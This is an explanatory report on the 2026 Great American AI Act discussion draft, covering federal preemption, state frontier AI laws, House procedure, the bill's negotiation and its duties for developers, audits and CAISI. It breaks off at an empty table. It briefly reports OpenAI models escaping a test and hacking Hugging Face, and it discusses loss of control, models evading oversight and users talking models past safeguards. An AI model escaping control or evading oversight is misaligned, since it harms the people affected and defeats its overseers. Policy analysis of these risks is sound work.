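# The Great American AI Act draft: how it was received and its prospects in Congress

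## State AI laws, federal preemption and how a bill moves through the House

The Great American AI Act is a proposed U.S. federal law on artificial intelligence. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it on June 4, 2026 as a discussion draft, which is bill text published for comment before formal introduction. The 269-page draft would have placed safety duties on the companies that build the most powerful AI models and barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Its sponsors do not appear to have introduced it in that form. Its rules for the most advanced models went into a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23, 2026.

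The draft's bar on state laws reopened a debate that began in Congress in spring 2025 over whether the federal government should stop states from regulating AI and what it should offer in exchange.

### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Its basis is the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law supreme over conflicting state law. *Federal Preemption* (2023), a Congressional Research Service primer by Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, describes two types. In express preemption, Congress writes a clause that names what it is overriding. In implied preemption, courts infer the override from the rest of the statute, either because federal rules fill a field so completely that they leave states no room, or because a state law conflicts with the federal one or obstructs its purpose.

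Congress decides how much a federal law overrides state law, and the minimum wage is probably the easiest example. The federal wage law sets a national minimum and expressly lets states require more. The Department of Labor quotes a court's description of it as "a national floor under which wage protections cannot drop." If Congress rewrote that law as a ceiling, a state that now requires $15 an hour could no longer enforce its figure, and the lower federal wage would be the only legal minimum anywhere. Some federal laws do set ceilings. Duke University's *Understanding Federal Preemption* (2022) gives the example of the federal law on cigarette labels, which displaces state and local rules on the subject.

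A federal AI law could set a floor, which would let California require more of AI companies than Congress does, or a ceiling, which would prevent that even if Congress required very little. A moratorium on state AI laws is the extreme case of a ceiling, because it blocks state requirements while imposing almost no federal ones.

The general arguments about preemption are old. Adkins and colleagues write that supporters of broad preemption point to the benefits of uniform national rules and the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents value states' freedom to experiment and voters' closer control over state governments. They also point to state courts, which can compensate people for injuries that federal regulators did not foresee.

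Courts look first to a statute's text to decide which state laws Congress meant to override, so the wording of a preemption clause matters a great deal. The Supreme Court has sometimes presumed that Congress did not intend to displace the states' traditional powers, but it has applied that presumption unevenly, and in 2016 it suggested that the presumption does not apply to express preemption clauses. A state therefore cannot count on judges to read a vague clause in its favor. Even a narrow clause does not fully protect state laws, since the Court has found implied preemption in statutes that also had an express clause. Congress can add a savings clause, which lists kinds of state law that survive, but its effect also depends on the exact words.

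### The state laws at stake

Three states have passed laws aimed at frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI models. All three laws use the same threshold of more than 10^26 computing operations in training. They place the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers," whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding year.

California was first, with its legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which became law on September 29, 2025. It requires developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Governor Gavin Newsom called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it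 in the new year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended version is the one that applies, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes it as closer to California's law. Illinois came third with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed a month after the federal draft appeared, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

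| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 2025; final version March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
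| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |

The core duty in all three is to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework," which explains how the company tests for catastrophic risk, what it does about the risks it finds, and how it keeps its models from being stolen. None of the three sets a level of safety that a model has to reach. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a company that fails to comply with its own framework violates the act. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its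 developer's or user's control.

Under both the New York and the Illinois text, the duty to report critical safety incidents covers the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit the most significant difference between the Illinois law and the other two. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee may not depend on the audit's findings. The auditor gets access to unredacted material. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

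The New York and Illinois laws also provide for companies to follow federal rules in place of state ones. If a federal law requires incident reports at least as strict as New York's, the state can let a company follow the federal reporting rules instead, provided it sends the state copies. Illinois goes further and will treat a company as complying with its whole act if the company follows an equivalent federal law that requires outside audits at least as demanding as the state's. A federal statute that met these conditions could therefore spare companies much of the duplicate work without preempting either state law.

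California's AB 2013 applies to generative AI systems available to Californians, whatever their size, and requires developers to post a summary of their training data covering twelve topics. Newsom signed it in September 2024, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, arguing among other things that it violates the First Amendment. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* reports that the trial court refused to suspend the law while the case goes on, a ruling that Chambers and Partners' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) dates to March 4, 2026. xAI appealed, and in the summer the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* said a decision from the appeals court was expected later in the year.

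On the day the federal draft came out, only the two California laws were in force. Since then, the pressure in California has been for stricter rules. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it after the company's models escaped a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). In November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

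### The attempts to override them

The first serious attempt at preemption was a moratorium in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the Republican budget package of 2025. It would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws that limit or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Laws that made AI easier to build or use could stay. Republicans needed no Democratic votes because they were using reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, but they were divided over the moratorium. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas championed it, and negotiators cut it to five years in search of a compromise, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then forced a vote on removing it, which passed the Senate 99 to 1 in July 2025.

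That number has come up in debate over every preemption proposal since, and it probably overstates the opposition. The compromise had collapsed before the vote, and Cruz himself voted to remove the language. Blackburn did not object to preemption as such, and in March 2026 she released her own draft AI bill, which would override conflicting state laws. The vote does show that almost no senator would go on record for a long freeze on state laws with so little federal regulation to replace them.

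Supporters tried again that autumn. On November 19, 2025, Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) that Republican lawmakers were circulating new preemption language. They hoped to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defense policy bill. Congress passes the bill every year, which makes it attractive to lawmakers with provisions that might fail alone. President Trump also wanted preemption and declared that month that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard." But the newsletter Transformer noted objections from Republican governors, including Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. The defense bill passed without the language.

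Transformer had by then published a leaked draft of an executive order that pursued the same goal without Congress. Trump signed the final order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence," on December 11, 2025. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot by itself cancel a state statute, so this one worked through lawsuits, money and agency rules. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, followed up each instruction six months later:

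- The Justice Department was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It did so on January 9, 2026, and was the only agency to meet its deadline.
- The Commerce Department was to identify "onerous" state AI laws and make states that have them ineligible for certain federal broadband money. By late June it had published neither the list nor the funding notice.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones. It had to wait for Commerce's list, so it was stuck too.
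- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when federal consumer protection law overrides state AI rules. Its statement was more than two months late.

Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) described the administration's effort as stalled in the courts. Jung's account suggests the agencies were the bigger problem, because the task force had won its first case. In April xAI sued Colorado over its AI Act, which targets discrimination by automated systems. The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, the state agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and a court blocked the law within three days. Colorado legislators then moved to replace the act with a narrower one.

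Still, lawsuits are a slow way to remove state AI laws, because each challenges one law and the challenger has to prove that law unconstitutional. In Colorado, the government also had a private company to bring the case. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, opposed the communications commission's part in the plan. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has fought every federal preemption move since the order and maintains that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, sees a legitimate federal role in AI policy but agrees that only Congress can broadly preempt state laws. The White House seemed to reach a similar view, since in March 2026 it published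 a framework asking Congress to pass a statute.

### From discussion draft to law

A discussion draft has no legal standing or bill number, and no committee can vote on it. The formal process starts when a member of the House introduces a bill and the clerks give it a number, such as H.R. 9925. The Speaker then refers it to the committee that handles its subject. A bill that touches several subjects can go to several committees and can stall in any of them.

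Most bills never get out of committee. The committee's chair decides whether a bill gets a hearing and then a markup, the meeting at which members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full House. The chair doesn't have to schedule either. Members can force a bill out of committee with a petition, but this rarely works because it takes 218 signatures, a majority of the House.

If the committee approves the bill, House leaders decide whether and when it reaches the floor. A contested bill normally comes up under terms set by the Rules Committee, which the majority party controls, and needs a simple majority to pass. For bills with wide support, leaders can use a faster procedure that allows only a short debate and no floor amendments, but requires the support of two-thirds of those voting.

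The Senate must pass the same text. Ending debate there usually takes 60 votes, except under special procedures such as reconciliation. Republicans held 53 seats in the 119th Congress, which began in January 2025, so a standalone AI bill needed at least seven senators from outside the party. This is one reason for a Republican to want a Democratic co-author. If the Senate changes the bill, the two chambers must agree on a single version before it goes to the president. The president can sign or veto it, and Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

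Each Congress lasts two years, and the 119th ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by then dies, even if a committee has approved it or the House has passed it. A member of the next Congress can reintroduce the same text, but it gets a new number and is referred to committees again, and their members and chairs may have changed.

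## How Obernolte and Trahan came to write a joint draft

Jay Obernolte began 2026 with the outline of an AI bill, no Democratic partner and little support from his own party's leaders. He wanted a single statute that would override state laws and set federal rules, and he knew Republicans could not pass it alone. "[T]o do anything substantive, we need 60 votes in the Senate," he said in a February speech, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte*. He took months to find a Democrat who would accept preemption, as Bullock recounts in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026).

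### Obernolte's search for a Democrat

Obernolte is a former computer engineer who sits on two House committees, Energy and Commerce and Science, Space, and Technology. In the previous Congress, he and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, led a bipartisan House task force on AI. Its 255-page report, released in December 2024, described several options for preemption, including federal floors and ceilings. Obernolte preferred to decide the matter "issue by issue," according to Route Fifty's *Lawmaker favors 'issue by issue' approach to AI regulation* (2025). He also wanted the House to turn the task force into a select committee. Nearly every policy committee had a part in AI regulation, and he thought they needed "a nucleus to jumpstart that," as the Ripon Society's *Obernolte, Bera Discuss Future of AI* (2025) quotes him. Republican leaders did not renew the task force.

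Three months later Obernolte was defending the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which is hard to reconcile with going issue by issue. He said a patchwork of state rules was "the fastest way to secure Chinese dominance of AI," KQED reported. By February 2026 he was calling the moratorium "a messaging amendment" that he had never expected to get out of committee, according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a 'long-term solution,' lawmaker says* (2026). That account plays down a measure that passed the House with his support. Still, he had said at the committee's 2025 meeting that "No one believes that AI should be unregulated," News From The States reported, and in 2026 he insisted that preemption and federal rules go through together. He told Politico that preemption alone would amount to no regulation, and that "I don't blame people for being uncomfortable with that" (*The Hill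 Republican who could get a deal on AI*, 2026).

AI companies' lobbyists had reached the same view after two failed attempts to block state laws with only Republican votes. Four senior industry representatives told Politico that House leaders were keeping Obernolte out of important negotiations, including the autumn 2025 push to put preemption in the defense bill. A Democratic aide described him as "their lead guy on AI, put in a corner." Obernolte's spokesman disputed this, and by the time the draft came out Obernolte chaired the House Republican Policy Committee. But Majority Leader Steve Scalise had said in January that America should keep its lead "by innovating — not by regulating."

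The Energy and Commerce seat probably mattered more than the party post. That committee handles interstate commerce and consumer protection, so a bill that regulates AI companies and overrides state law would normally go there. The moratorium started there too. Obernolte's seat on the Science Committee also helped, because that committee oversees the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is the Commerce Department office that tests advanced AI models, and Obernolte wanted to write it into law.

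Obernolte sat on the committee but could not schedule a hearing or a markup. He and Trahan were both on its commerce subcommittee, but neither had a leadership role on the committee, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. IAPP's *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption* reports that the committee's chair, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, was pursuing preemption separately.

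The obvious Democratic partners turned Obernolte down on preemption. Lieu did introduce the American Leadership in AI Act with him on April 27, which combined more than 20 proposals, many based on the task force's recommendations, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026). But Lieu balked at preemption, and so did Sam Liccardo, a moderate who represents Silicon Valley and wanted a deal, as Wendler, Bordelon and colleagues reported in *Congress set to unveil AI draft that would preempt state laws* (2026). Liccardo, who had held talks with Obernolte earlier in the year, called him open-minded but said that he "has constraints on his side of the aisle."

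### Why Trahan joined

Lori Trahan was in her fourth term and had spent years on bills to make social media companies more transparent. Before her election she had been a chief of staff on Capitol Hill and worked at a technology startup. She joined because of Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. It could find thousands of security flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic judged it too dangerous to release to the public. "After Mythos, I went to work," Trahan wrote in *Congress must act now on AI*, an op-ed for CommonWealth Beacon published during the talks. She argued that no federal law governed how companies built or tested such systems and that no independent auditor checked their safety claims.

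The timing fits Trahan's account, since word of her talks with Obernolte came out within weeks of the Mythos announcement. Mythos explains why she joined, but Obernolte's work on the bill began earlier. His February plan already paired preemption with safety checks on advanced models.

Trahan described her terms a week after the draft's release in a podcast interview, Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). "We didn't start with preemption," she said of the negotiation. Her position was "I will preempt, but only if we're setting the strongest possible federal standard." Without such a standard, she said, preemption was just a moratorium, and she would not sign on to one. She also insisted that states keep full authority over how companies deploy AI and how people use it, for example in hiring, housing and health care.

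In Politico's *House talks look at blocking some state AI laws* (2026), published on May 15, three people familiar with the talks said that Obernolte leaned toward light or even voluntary vetting of the top developers, while Trahan wanted to make them share data with the government. The two were also discussing a sunset, an expiry date that would let states regulate frontier development again after two years. The published draft required disclosure and outside audits for the largest developers and set the sunset at three years. Trahan seems to have won the first point and conceded a year on the second. That looks like a trade, but this is a guess based only on the reported talks and the published draft.

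Trahan was careful in describing her side of the bargain. Her CommonWealth Beacon op-ed never used the word "preemption" and proposed a federal standard for model development that would draw on "the strongest provisions from the states." Her office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, issued with the draft, said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and used "preempt" only for other state laws, such as California's rule on training data summaries. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* noted that the bill makes no such distinction. The distinction has some basis, because the draft would have put similar duties in federal law and let state attorneys general enforce them. However, the draft would also have blocked state legislatures from tightening those duties.

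Trahan negotiated without the explicit blessing of her party's leaders, according to Politico's *The Democrat who thinks she can land an AI deal with Republicans* (2026). House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries had set up a Democratic commission on AI, which was working on a plan for after the midterm elections, when Democrats hoped to control the House. Lieu, who helped lead the commission, said of the Obernolte talks, "I have not been read in." One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, worried about "undermining the caucus's position on AI." Trahan had something to lose, because she already helped run House Democrats' messaging and was a possible candidate for a higher leadership post. She answered that she could not tell people who had lost their jobs, or been through a catastrophe, that "we were just waiting until we had the gavels."

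### The White House moves

The Trump administration had published its own request to Congress on March 20. The White House's *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) included a modest passage on frontier models that asked Congress to ensure national security agencies had the technical capacity to understand them. The framework was otherwise mostly deregulatory. It called on Congress to preempt state laws on AI developers' liability and shield developers from lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). It also told Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules.

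Obernolte was reportedly coordinating with the administration, but how closely is unclear. The draft followed the wording of the March request better than its purpose. It relied on CAISI, which already existed, instead of creating a new agency, but it gave CAISI and the Commerce Department the power to write binding rules.

By May the White House was having much the same argument as Obernolte and Trahan. Mythos had alarmed officials, and some now wanted mandatory vetting of new models, or even required government approval before release. Others still wanted to leave companies alone. On June 2, two days before the draft came out, President Trump chose a voluntary scheme in Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Agencies had until August 1 to design a framework for developers to work with the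 government before releasing a model, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Under the order, participating companies would give the government up to 30 days of access before other trusted partners got the model. A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

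The order made it easier for a Republican to support a bill about catastrophic risk. Zweifel-Keegan thinks the draft's focus would have seemed "discordant" before Trump's change of direction. But the order could also be a reason to do nothing more, and it did not address state laws, the issue the industry most wanted Congress to deal with. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was on Capitol Hill promoting the company's plan for federal oversight, as Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported. House Speaker Mike Johnson did not go as far as an endorsement, but he signaled that the Obernolte–Trahan group would be part of a larger discussion, which he promised to coordinate with the president.

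### The campaign in Massachusetts

Trahan faced opposition in Massachusetts long before anyone outside the talks could read the draft. Within hours of the first news reports, senior Democrats in the state legislature sent her a letter warning her not to block them from regulating AI. State Senator Michael Moore, one of the legislators who wrote to her, later had a call with her that both described as productive. But he told Politico that he still did not necessarily trust the Trump administration to carry out a federal law responsibly.

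In mid-May a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, and the consumer group Public Citizen announced a petition against the deal. It already had more than 3,800 signatures from Massachusetts voters, according to MacKenzie's *Voters Warn Trahan*. Over forty civil society groups then wrote to Trahan. On June 1 ARI started an advertising campaign in her district that asked voters to call her and tell her to oppose a ban on state AI laws (MacKenzie, *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*). One advertisement plays "Amazing Grace" over headlines about chatbots, including one about a mother who says a chatbot led her son to kill himself, according to MASSterList's *Keller on states' rights and a bizarre AI battle*.

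The headlines misdescribed what Trahan was negotiating. Politico had reported two weeks earlier that the deal would cover only laws on frontier developers, and the published draft left states free to regulate AI products once companies had deployed them. ARI's president, the former Oklahoma congressman Brad Carson, later acknowledged in the Boston Globe that the draft "does not ban every state AI law." The fear behind the advertisement was more reasonable. Some safety advocates expected companies to argue in court that a state's child safety rule would force them to change how they develop their models, and that federal law therefore blocked it. One of them told Politico that the bill would be "a litigation magnet."

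The same day, the Tech Oversight Project, another campaign group, released a poll of Trahan's district. *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026) found that large majorities opposed her efforts to "weaken" laws on chatbots and catastrophic risk. The draft's text was not yet public, so those voters were judging an opponent's description of it. Even so, the poll and the advertisements showed other Democrats how signing on might hurt them politically.

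### The release on June 4

Obernolte and Trahan published the draft on June 4 with a joint op-ed for Bloomberg Law, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They argued that only a law written by both parties would survive changes of Congress and president. They praised the states' "serious work" on frontier models but said protections should not depend on a person's zip code. They mentioned Trump's order and its voluntary 30-day review, and wrote that many people were asking whether the law could keep up.

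Four other members joined the release, two from each party. *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (Axios, 2026) called them co-sponsors, but their statements in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) show quite different levels of commitment.

The two Republicans backed the bill. Scott Franklin of Florida, who had been seeking more money for CAISI through appropriations, said he looked forward to "introducing this bill in the House." Erin Houchin of Indiana said it "strikes the right balance between innovation and consumer protection." She was also the only one of the six to mention state laws in her statement, warning against "a patchwork of fifty different state laws."

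The two Democrats mostly backed having a discussion. Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia said Congress had to "get a bipartisan conversation started" and did not comment on the text. Scott Peters of California called the draft "an encouraging first step" and added, "I really want to hear how the people affected feel about it." Neither promised to vote for it. Houchin and Peters sit on Energy and Commerce, but Franklin and Subramanyam do not. The draft therefore started with four friendly members on the committee that mattered most, one of them noncommittal.

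Obernolte and Trahan invited comments from anyone through a dedicated House email address. Trahan's office also posted a section-by-section summary and its FAQ, according to InsideLowell's *Trahan, GOP Colleague Draft AI Framework Discussion*. In the podcast interview, she called the draft "an opening bid, not a final answer" and asked critics to name the policies they wanted added, though she ruled out any likely to fail a First Amendment challenge. She planned round tables for later in June and wanted to build a coalition before filing the bill. She set no deadline for comments, although she had told reporters on June 9 that "something needs to happen this year," as Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026) reported.

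## What the draft asked of AI developers and of the states

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which Trahan called an opening bid, has four titles and 45 sections, not counting the short title. Most of the argument since has been about five of those sections. Three set duties for AI developers, one has CAISI oversee them, and one limits what states can regulate. These five sections and their definitions take up the first 76 of the draft's 269 pages.

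Much of the rest came from older bills. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists twelve bipartisan bills that went into the draft, four of them Obernolte's. The workforce title funded AI teaching and scholarships and had the Labor Department forecast employment in at least 15 occupations that AI may affect. The draft required employers who already have to give notice of a mass layoff to disclose whether AI was a substantial factor and estimate its share of the job losses. Other sections extended a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, raised penalties for fraud committed with AI, ordered a study of federal pressure on AI companies over speech, and created a national pool of computing resources for researchers. Zweifel-Keegan points out in *A view from DC* that the draft left out copyright, bias and child safety. Energy and Commerce was already handling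 child safety in a separate package.

### Which companies the duties covered

The safety duties applied to developers of frontier models, for which the draft kept the state laws' threshold of 10^26 computing operations. The count included any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer, so a company could not stay under the threshold by splitting its training into stages.

To count as a "frontier developer," a company had to have trained or started training such a model, and it and its affiliates had to have taken in more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A company above $500 million was a "large frontier developer" and had to do much more. The $50 million floor was new; the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws use revenue only to identify the large developers. The floor would have exempted a startup that had trained a frontier model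 with investors' money but had sold very little.

Trahan's office said in its FAQ that the Commerce Department could update key definitions by rule, but the draft does not clearly give the department that power. Under the draft, CAISI's director would recommend new definitions to Congress every year, starting in 2028, and Commerce could write criteria for when a change to a model is big enough to trigger new disclosures. Changing the 10^26 threshold would probably have taken another act of Congress.

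The draft's definition of catastrophic risk was close to New York's, except that the harm did not have to come from a single incident. Many smaller cyberattacks by the same model could therefore together count as a catastrophe.

### What developers had to publish and report

Within a year of enactment, each large developer had to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. This document had to explain:

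- the thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it tests models against them
- how the results affect its decisions to release a model or use it internally
- how it uses outside parties to assess risks and precautions
- how it protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- how it manages risks from its own use of a model, including the risk that the model gets around the company's oversight.

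The company had to review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with its reasons.

These requirements closely follow the state laws and also let a company choose its own thresholds. The main difference is that Commerce could have written rules on thresholds, methods for managing catastrophic risk and the minimum quality of the documents. Bullock considers this a major advantage over California's law, under which xAI can comply with a framework that describes its practices only in general terms.

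The second duty applied to every frontier developer, large or not. The developer had to publish a report on each new or substantially changed frontier model by the day it released the model. The report had to give basic facts such as the model's intended uses, languages and restrictions, along with the results of any catastrophic-risk assessments made under the company's framework. Smaller developers did not need a framework, so their reports could have contained very little about risk. Companies could redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they explained why, but could not knowingly make false statements about catastrophic risk. Developers did not need permission to release a model.

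Developers of either size also had to report critical safety incidents. The draft counted three kinds:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration
- a failure of the model's risk-mitigation measures
- loss of control of the model.

The draft required a report even if the incident hurt nobody, unlike the New York and Illinois rules on stolen weights. The second kind of incident was especially broad. Read literally, it might have included any case in which a user talked a model out of its safeguards, although Commerce could have narrowed this by rule.

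Developers normally had to report an incident to CAISI within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the deadline was 24 hours. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* says these urgent reports went to CAISI, but the draft itself sent them to a law enforcement agency. The draft also made the 24-hour rule an exception to the 15-day rule. On a strict reading, developers might have had to report the most dangerous incidents only to law enforcement. That was probably a drafting mistake.

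The draft also required CAISI to set up a confidential channel for large developers to report catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. It gave no schedule for these reports and did not clearly require companies to file any.

The cybersecurity title also required large developers to give maintainers of critical open-source software access to any frontier model with cybersecurity or software engineering capabilities, so that the maintainers could find and fix flaws. This looks like a response to Mythos. Maintainers had to be based in the United States, and developers could put reasonable controls on the access. The section set no penalty for refusing.

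### The auditors and CAISI

The audits were the most ambitious part of the draft. A large developer would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private auditor licensed by CAISI, within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The IVO would check whether the company was obeying the law and following its own framework, and judge whether the framework and the company's precautions were good enough.

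The draft required precautions adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each was. No state law has such a test, but the draft's is loose. Read as simple arithmetic, it would allow a model with $500 billion in expected benefits and a one-in-ten chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is $100 billion. On that reading, it also would not matter that the people who benefit may not be the people at risk.

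The draft required a company to hire an auditor, give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and keep the audit files for five years. Within 30 days of each audit, the company had to send CAISI a report on the findings and its planned fixes, with the auditor's signed opinion on whether the fixes were adequate. The draft penalized companies for failing to do these things, but it did not clearly require them to pass the audit. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that nothing in the draft forced a company to carry out the auditor's recommendations. A company could have failed an audit and kept selling the model, unless the government found a way to prevent this by rule.

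The public would also have learned less than under the Illinois law, because the draft did not require companies to publish any audit findings. It sent the audit reports to CAISI and to any state attorney general who signed up for them, and exempted the reports from freedom of information requests. CAISI would have published only periodic summaries of the findings across companies.

To get a license, an auditor had to show that it was independent of the AI industry and explain its methods. CAISI had to revoke the license if the methods became obsolete or the models the auditor had verified turned out not to be safe enough. In return, the auditor got broad protection from lawsuits. If a model it had audited caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the auditor only for death or serious physical injury, and only if they proved willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The draft seems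 to have borrowed these limits from the federal law that protects makers of pandemic vaccines and treatments, since one clause still refers to a "covered countermeasure administered to" the injured person.

CAISI would have needed to grow quickly to run this system. The draft authorized $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029 and let CAISI charge fees to auditors and large developers. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. Trahan's office put CAISI's current appropriation at $15 million, but Transformer reports that only $10 million of CAISI's funding this year came from appropriations and that most of the rest came from a loan.

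The timetable was also tight. Commerce had 60 days to establish the center and another three months to appoint a director. That could have left about seven months to write the licensing rules, take public comments and license the first auditors before companies had to hire them.

Commentators differ on whether the draft would have kept CAISI inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where it is now. Roll Call treated it as part of NIST under the draft, while Bullock and Transformer read the draft as moving it out. The U.S. Department of Commerce said CAISI "will continue to operate within NIST" when it described the center's current role.

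The text supports Bullock and Transformer, since its plain reading is that CAISI would be a separate center within Commerce. The Secretary of Commerce would establish the center and appoint its director and staff, and the director would collaborate with NIST's laboratories. No provision places the center in NIST, though none expressly forbids it, and the director would post some rules on NIST's website. The distinction matters because NIST mainly writes voluntary standards, while CAISI would have licensed auditors and written binding rules for them.

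### Penalties, lawsuits and whistleblowers

A developer that broke the reporting or audit rules would have faced a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. Zweifel-Keegan sees this as a vast increase over the state laws, while the Future of Privacy Forum thinks it may be less strict. Which penalty is larger depends on how long the violation lasts. A company that published its framework 30 days late could have owed $30 million under the draft. For a repeat violation lasting one day, New York and Illinois can fine a company $3 million, three times the draft's maximum.

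The U.S. attorney general could sue for penalties or a court order requiring a company to comply. State attorneys general could do the same once they had opted in to receive the reports. If the federal government sued first, however, states could not sue the same company over the same violations while that case was pending. If it sued after a state had, the state's case had to pause and could resume only if a court dismissed the federal case without a binding decision on the merits. The federal government could therefore have replaced a state's case with its own, even if it did not intend to pursue the matter hard.

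The draft gave members of the public no new right to sue developers for breaking these rules. It left existing state claims alone, so a person injured by an AI product could still have sued under ordinary product liability law.

The whistleblower section applied to all employers, not just frontier developers. It barred them from retaliating against workers or contractors who told a regulator, law enforcement, Congress or a supervisor about an AI-related violation of federal law. A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department did not decide within 180 days. Remedies included reinstatement and double back pay, and employers could not use contracts to force these cases into arbitration.

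The main gap in the whistleblower section was that it covered only violations of federal law. An engineer who warned the government about a dangerous model would have had no protection unless they reasonably believed that someone was breaking a federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover warnings about serious dangers even when no law is being broken, as Bullock notes. Obernolte had sponsored a House bill of the same name. Unlike the reporting and audit rules, the whistleblower section had no expiry date, but once those rules lapsed there would have been fewer federal AI violations to report.

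### An example: a release in March and an incident in June

Suppose the draft had become law on January 1, 2027. A developer with $2 billion in revenue in 2027 releases a new frontier model on March 1, 2028. On June 5, it discovers that someone has copied the model's weights. A week later its auditor concludes that the company's precautions, which had passed the last audit, are no longer adequate. The auditor has seven days to report this to CAISI and does so on June 19. The next regular audit ends on July 15.

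| What the developer owes | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|
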